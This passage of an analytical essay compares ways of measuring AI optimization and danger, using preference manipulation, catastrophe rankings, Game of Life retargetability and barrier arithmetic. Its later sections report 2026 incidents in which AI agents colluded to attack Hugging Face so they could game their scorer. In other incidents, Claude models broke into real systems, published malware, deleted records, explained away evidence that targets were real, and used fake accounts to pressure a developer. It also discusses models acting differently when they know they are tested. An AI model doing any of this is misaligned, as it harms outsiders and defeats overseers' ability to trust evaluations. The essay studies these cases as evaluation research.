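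In another essay, Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to people too. If small differences in values are ruinous, most people may be "paperclippers relative to each other". For example, two people might both want as much pleasure in the world as possible but have slightly different ideas of what the best pleasure is. Today they might donate to the same hospitals, but if one of them controlled the reachable universe, that person might fill it with something the other considered almost worthless. Yudkowsky gives a life of simulated experiences, cut off from reality, as an example of a future without value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it.

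One reply is that people would come to agree if they thought about their values long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Carlsmith still thinks many other people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and doesn't conclude that other people are as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith concludes that people live together partly because nobody has unlimited power, so the balance of power matters as well as values. A commenter added that if everyone with different values were a threat, population growth would be bad for those already alive, and it doesn't seem to be.

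If optimization is measured by human preferences, the choice of whose preferences to use may matter most for the most powerful systems. People who agree about nearly every outcome they could bring about today may disagree about the extreme outcomes that only such systems could reach.

### Preferences that the system has changed

A system can also improve its score by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob values each round of conspiracy content at −100, and the converted Bob values it at +100. After ten rounds, the AI's score depends on which Bob is judging:

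| Preferences used | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 |
| The preferences he has at the start of each round | +800 |
| The preferences he ends up with | +1,000 |

People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a measure based on their original preferences penalizes a system for helping them do so. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user was bound to question them later. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, his original preferences would likewise favour keeping him one.

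The numbers don't determine which judge is right. If the example were piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose and find that each either risks rewarding influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. One option lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the action to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule would require the AI to do nothing.

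### Catastrophes that almost everyone would rank near the bottom

These disagreements may not matter much for the largest dangers. Korinek and Balwit observe that a society can agree A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call this a partial ordering, and count a system as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings people agree on. Almost everyone would rank human extinction near the bottom, and most would also rank a permanent loss of control over their future there.

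When people agree, most of the difficulties in combining their preferences disappear. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, and everyone ranks the same two catastrophes as the worst two. A system that causes either one scores at least 2 bits downwards, no matter whose ranking the evaluator uses. An option that everyone ranks last loses every vote, so it can't be part of a cycle like the one with Ann, Ben and Cara. If everyone is worse off, total utility falls no matter what units the evaluator chooses for each person.

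Armstrong and Mindermann's result also becomes less troubling. To call extinction bad, an evaluator needs to assume only that people who run from a fire want to escape it, rather than wanting to burn and failing. Behaviour doesn't prove this, but few people would dispute it.

The agreement isn't unanimous, however. Some people think only preventing suffering matters, and they might welcome a world with nobody in it. An evaluator who requires unanimity therefore can't count extinction as bad, and one who accepts near-unanimity has to decide how much agreement is enough. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree about less.

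Loss of control is a less definite outcome than extinction. A permanent dictatorship run by machines would horrify almost everyone, but some people might accept an AI that governed well and kept them comfortable. A persuasive system might convince more people to accept this. An evaluator who judged the outcome by people's preferences after they were persuaded might then find no catastrophe.

People who rank the outcomes identically can also disagree about how much risk to take. Suppose two people both prefer a cure for cancer to life as it is now, and life as it is now to extinction. Both value life as it is now at 0 and the cure at +1, but one values extinction at −99 and the other at −999. The first would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1% for the cure, and the second only up to 0.1%. If an AI offered the cure with a 0.5% risk of extinction, they would disagree about whether to release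 the AI.

People's preferences agree enough for us to call certain outcomes catastrophic and to rank a system that makes them more likely below an otherwise identical one that doesn't. This agreement doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking, and it helps little in judging a recommender that pleases some users and harms others.

### The baseline and the list of outcomes

People's preferences largely determine how detailed the list of outcomes should be. The list must separate two outcomes if someone affected cares about the difference. If a hospital's list contains only "the patient lives" and "the patient dies", the measure won't account for pain. Distinctions that nobody cares about don't change Yudkowsky's score, as long as the baseline assigns probabilities to outcomes. Dividing "it rains" into a million patterns of raindrops wouldn't change the score, because people would rank the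 patterns equally and the patterns' probabilities would add up to the original probability of rain.

Human preferences don't determine what baseline an evaluator should compare a system with, but the purpose of the measurement often does. A government deciding whether to allow a system can compare the world with it to the world without it, while a court might compare what a company did with what the law required. Someone choosing between two systems by expected utility doesn't need a baseline. If people can expect a utility of 7 with one system and 5 with the other, the difference is 2 regardless of what would have happened without either.

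It is especially hard to choose a baseline for judging whether an AI has manipulated someone. Carroll and colleagues compare a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing, so an AI that does nothing can't count as influencing anyone. For Armstrong and Mindermann, an AI overrides a person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their own choices serve those preferences badly. They compare this with the best situation the AI could have created, and see "no natural zero or default". By their standard, an AI that could have made someone perfectly rational but left them alone has overridden their preferences. The two standards can therefore give opposite results for the same inactive AI, even when both are applied with the same assumptions about what the person wants.

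### How much of the worry is left

Measuring optimization by human preferences removes the worry about arbitrary rankings. Nobody can make a coin or a rock count as a powerful optimizer, or excuse a deadly machine, by inventing a goal that it achieved.

Using human preferences moves the difficulty of attributing goals from machines to people. Instead of working out what the system wants, evaluators must work out what people want, which people count, and whether to trust their preferences from before or after the system influenced them. This is an improvement, because people can say what they want and object when an evaluator gets it wrong. But some disputes about an AI's score are then political or moral, and better measurement of the machine won't end them.

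Measuring optimization by human preferences still requires a baseline, which depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. Knowing what people want also doesn't help to decide whether a machine has goals of its own, or which goal, if any, best predicts what it will do. The arguments about power-seeking and hidden aims depend on whether the machine has such goals.

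## Dangerous systems that each measure misses

A measure based only on a machine's goals, or only on what people want, will misjudge some systems. It may flag a harmless system as dangerous, or give a reassuring score to one that could kill people.

### Chess engines, asteroids and overheating tanks

A modern chess engine scores very high on a system-goal measure. The aim of winning explains nearly all its moves, and a program that plays as well takes far more space to write down than the rules of chess. But the engine harms nobody, because its goal concerns only the pieces on a board and it can only choose moves. If a government required a licence for every machine above a certain score, chess engines would need one before a clumsy program that runs a power station did.

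An asteroid heading for Earth is dangerous, but it scores low on all three measures. It makes no decisions, so its MEG score is 0 for every utility function. Kosoy's measure puts it near zero, like the rock that rolls downhill, and it fails Flint's test because, like a satellite, it stays on its new course after a push. The low scores indicate that a single push might be enough to save us, but they don't measure how many people would die without it.

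Industrial processes can run out of control in a similar way. Suppose a tank of chemicals gives off 100 kilowatts of heat at 60°C, and twice as much for every 10° it warms up. If the cooling system can remove at most 300 kilowatts, then above about 76° the tank keeps getting hotter until it bursts. A little extra cooling won't save a tank that is already at 80°, so Flint's definition might count it as a weak optimizing system. But doubling the cooling raises the limit to about 86°, and the tank then cools down because it has no mechanism for finding another way to burst.

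A human-preference measure gets all three cases right. It is less reliable for systems that people can redirect or that respond to precautions.

### Systems that take their goals from someone else

A chess engine is safe partly because nobody can easily give it a different kind of goal. A programmer could make it try to lose by adding one minus sign, but no small change would make it break into a bank. An AI agent built on a language model may need only a new instruction to pursue a different kind of goal.

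Flint calls this property retargetability. Two AI researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, worked out a definition of it in the Game of Life, a miniature world that the mathematician John Conway invented. The world is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An agent in this world is just a pattern of cells, made of the same material as its surroundings. Krakovna and Kumar define two properties of a pattern p:

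- p is robust for a target P, within a set of surroundings C, if P comes about whenever p starts out in any of the surroundings in C.
- p is retargetable for a set of targets G if there is a set of surroundings C such that, for each target in G, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for that target within C.

In the Game of Life, a pattern called the glider gun fires a stream of small travelling patterns called gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid, so the gun is retargetable for four targets. People have also built computers out of Game of Life cells, and changing the input on such a computer's tape can give it any of an enormous number of targets. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to decide whether a change is small. They suggest counting the altered cells, measuring the area they cover, or using the length of the shortest description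 of the change.

They also suspect a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability. If a small change to the tape gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that hits the tape may do the same. Similarly, an AI agent that obeys written instructions may also obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page.

As with the requests for bread and for a bomb, only a human-preference measure gives an obedient agent a score that depends on who uses it. Say that an ordinary request does 1 unit of good and a request for help with an attack does 500 units of damage. If a fraction q of requests are malicious, the average effect of a request is

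(1 − q) × 1 − q × 500 = 1 − 501q

The score is positive only if fewer than about 1 request in 500 is malicious. A company that tested the agent on its own staff might get a score close to 1. If it then released the agent to the public and 1% of requests were malicious, the score would fall to about −4, even though the agent hadn't changed.

The company could guard against this by scoring the agent under every instruction it might receive and checking the worst score as well as the average. But it would then measure how well the agent pursues each of many goals, which is what a system-goal measure does.

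### Four routes to the same harm

Even a correct forecast of the harm can hide whether people face a hazard or an adversary. Imagine that four routes lead to the same harmful outcome. An unguided process takes one of them at random and stops if it meets a barrier. A system that pursues the outcome takes any route that is open. With no barriers, both reach the outcome every time, so a measure based on results gives them the same score. They come apart when people start blocking routes (an original calculation):

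| Routes blocked | Unguided process reaches the harm | Goal-pursuing system reaches the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Each of the four barriers against the unguided process prevents a quarter of the harm. Against the goal-pursuing system, the first three prevent none of the harm and the fourth prevents all of it. People who could afford only three barriers should build them against the unguided process, but should spend the money on something else if they face the goal-pursuing system.

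Barriers can also fail. If each of the four holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the unguided process gets through 10% of the time. A system that can try every route gets through unless all four barriers hold, so its chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

An evaluator can repair the measure by scoring the harm under many interventions, not just under present conditions. Turner's measure and the power score already do this in part, because they allow for the system's responses. But four routes allow 16 combinations of barriers, and 20 routes allow more than a million. Nobody can test that many, so the evaluator has to predict most of the results from a few. One such prediction, "It will take any route that is open", attributes a target to the system, so the repaired measure relies on goals again.

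A system can have a target in this sense without having a motive. Flood water takes whichever channel is open, so blocking three channels out of four sends all of it down the last one. For someone deciding how many channels to block, water is as bad as an adversary. Unlike water, an adversary might still interfere with the people who maintain the barriers once all four channels are blocked.

The harm may also be a side effect of some other goal. If a delivery robot's four shortest routes all cross a flower bed, it will still cross the bed when three of them are blocked, just as it would if it were trying to ruin the flowers. Opening a shorter route around the bed would distinguish the robot from a vandal, because only the robot would take it.

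### A substitute standing by

Comparing the world with and without a system can go wrong when something else would have produced the same result. Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob, and does. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She couldn't have avoided shooting him, but she still seems responsible because the chip never did anything.

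Daniel Filan adapts the story in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* to challenge any definition on which a system optimizes for a result if that result is more likely with the system than without it. Suppose someone is playing Go reasonably well and thinking hard about how to win. The player doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing terribly. If the player wins 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%, removing the player raises their side's chances by 29 percentage points, so on such a definition the player isn't optimizing to win.

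The change in expected human utility, ΔU, can fail in the same way. Suppose one machine cuts off a city's electricity, and a second would have done so if the first hadn't. The city would have lost power even without the first machine, and the second did nothing, so ΔU doesn't show harm from either one. Comparing the outcome with a world that has neither machine reveals the loss, and the same method works for harms that no single system steers. Measures of counterfactual harm require the same choice about what to hold fixed.

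Removing both machines shows that the pair is dangerous, but to assess each one, an evaluator has to ask what it would do if the other weren't there. Both are disposed to cut the power, including the one that has never acted. A disposition to bring about the same outcome in many circumstances is close to what researchers mean by a goal, so this fix also draws on the system-goal measure. MEG handles the Go player correctly for the same reason. It scores the player's choice of moves, and the aim of winning predicts those moves whether or not Shin is in the room. Filan thinks Flint's definition also gives the right answer, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

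A reply to Filan points out that a player who cared only about their side winning would do best to let Shin play. Carrying on makes sense if the player wants to win unaided, or to have fun, or doesn't know that Shin is there. This last possibility is a problem for measures that infer goals from results. The reply gives the example of a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she keeps pressing it. Someone who applied Kosoy's measure naively would conclude that she wants to destroy them.

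An observer could avoid this mistake by considering every situation that would look the same to the agent. If the button creates a painting in 99% of those situations and destroys one in the other 1%, each press is worth 0.98 paintings on average, and the agent's behaviour makes sense. But the observer needs a way to assign those probabilities. Using one set for every agent makes agents with different starting beliefs look foolish, and nobody has a general method for extracting an agent's own beliefs.

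A human-preference measure avoids this difficulty because it counts the lost paintings. But it doesn't show that telling the woman the truth would save the rest.

### Good behaviour that depends on circumstances

Some dangerous systems haven't harmed anyone yet. If a system does serious damage once in every 100,000 uses, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. With a million uses a day, it would do serious damage about ten times a day. Estimating ΔU from a record with no failures would miss this damage, even though the definition of ΔU covers rare results as well as common ones.

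Further tests will eventually expose failures that are merely rare. They may never expose a system that behaves well because someone is testing it or because it can't yet do anything worse. A measure based on the system's own goals can fail on the same record of good behavior, as it would for a delivery robot that carried the mail only to avoid attention. Similarly, a pattern in the Game of Life may be robust for many targets within a narrow set of surroundings, and only a wider set will rule some of them out.

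The remedy is to score what the system would do in other conditions. If evaluators can't create those conditions safely, they need a theory of why the system behaves as it does. That theory may be about the system's goals, beliefs or habits, but it can't be only about what people want.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered real outside systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as an alignment crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

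In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the case for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

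The goal of getting a passing score predicts much of this. It explains why the agents worked on several ways of fooling the scorer at once, and it helps explain why activity fell when the attack revealed little about scoring, although many runs had also ended by then. It doesn't explain as well why some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. A goal shared by the group explains this better, though some of those agents had already concluded that they couldn't pass.

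A measure of how well the agents pursued a passing score would miss the harm to Hugging Face. A human-preference measure would register the harm if it were applied to all 700 agents together, but not if it were applied to one agent at a time, because removing any one agent would probably have made little difference when hundreds of others could take its place. Neither measure shows how much further the agents might have gone, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

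Each of Anthropic's cases involved one model working alone. Anthropic reported in July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, and it later found a fourth. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise. It did find recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their targets were real.

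Anthropic also reran parts of three incidents to see what the models would do if a safeguard blocked their actions. There were only a few of these reruns, but they amount to the four-route test:

| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did in reruns after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 computers installed, and entered a company's database | Often tried similar actions, which the safeguard blocked again |
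| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | Generally stopped attacking the real target |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realized the system was real | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Judged by effects, Opus 4.7 looks at least as bad as Mythos 5 because it destroyed a real company's records, but Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic believes all 15 computers belonged to security companies that were checking new software in isolation, and the website that hosted the software removed it within an hour. The damage could have been much greater if ordinary users had installed it first. The internal model's record also makes it look safer than it is. It stopped during the real incident, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

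Like the woman with the button, Mythos 5 expressed a mistaken belief: it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But her evidence supported her mistake, and most of Mythos 5's evidence apparently did not. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by it clearly identifying such evidence as real.

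Further reruns tested how evidence that the target was real would have changed Mythos 5's behavior. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real target raised the share of runs in which it admitted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original route, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. We would expect it to look for a harmless substitute if the harm was a side effect of trying to finish the exercise, as with the robot and the flower bed, but not if harm was the goal. Yet the model was willing to accept a serious risk of that side effect, and an evaluator who asked only whether it wanted to hurt anyone would have missed the danger.

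In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to the real world. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training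 or because they know when they are being tested. If they know, the reruns show how the models tend to act in tests, and they may act differently elsewhere.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is subject to the same uncertainty. It argues that misalignment in the models it covers was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its stated limitations include the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

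Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on that report.

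A low risk that rests on limited ability may not last. The following numbers are invented, but they show why the reason for a low score matters:

| System | Chance that it attempts something catastrophic | Chance that an attempt succeeds today | Risk today | Risk if half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but willing | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Capable but rarely willing | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

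A human-preference measure gives both systems the same score today. If both become more capable and their dispositions stay the same, the first will be a hundred times as dangerous as the second.
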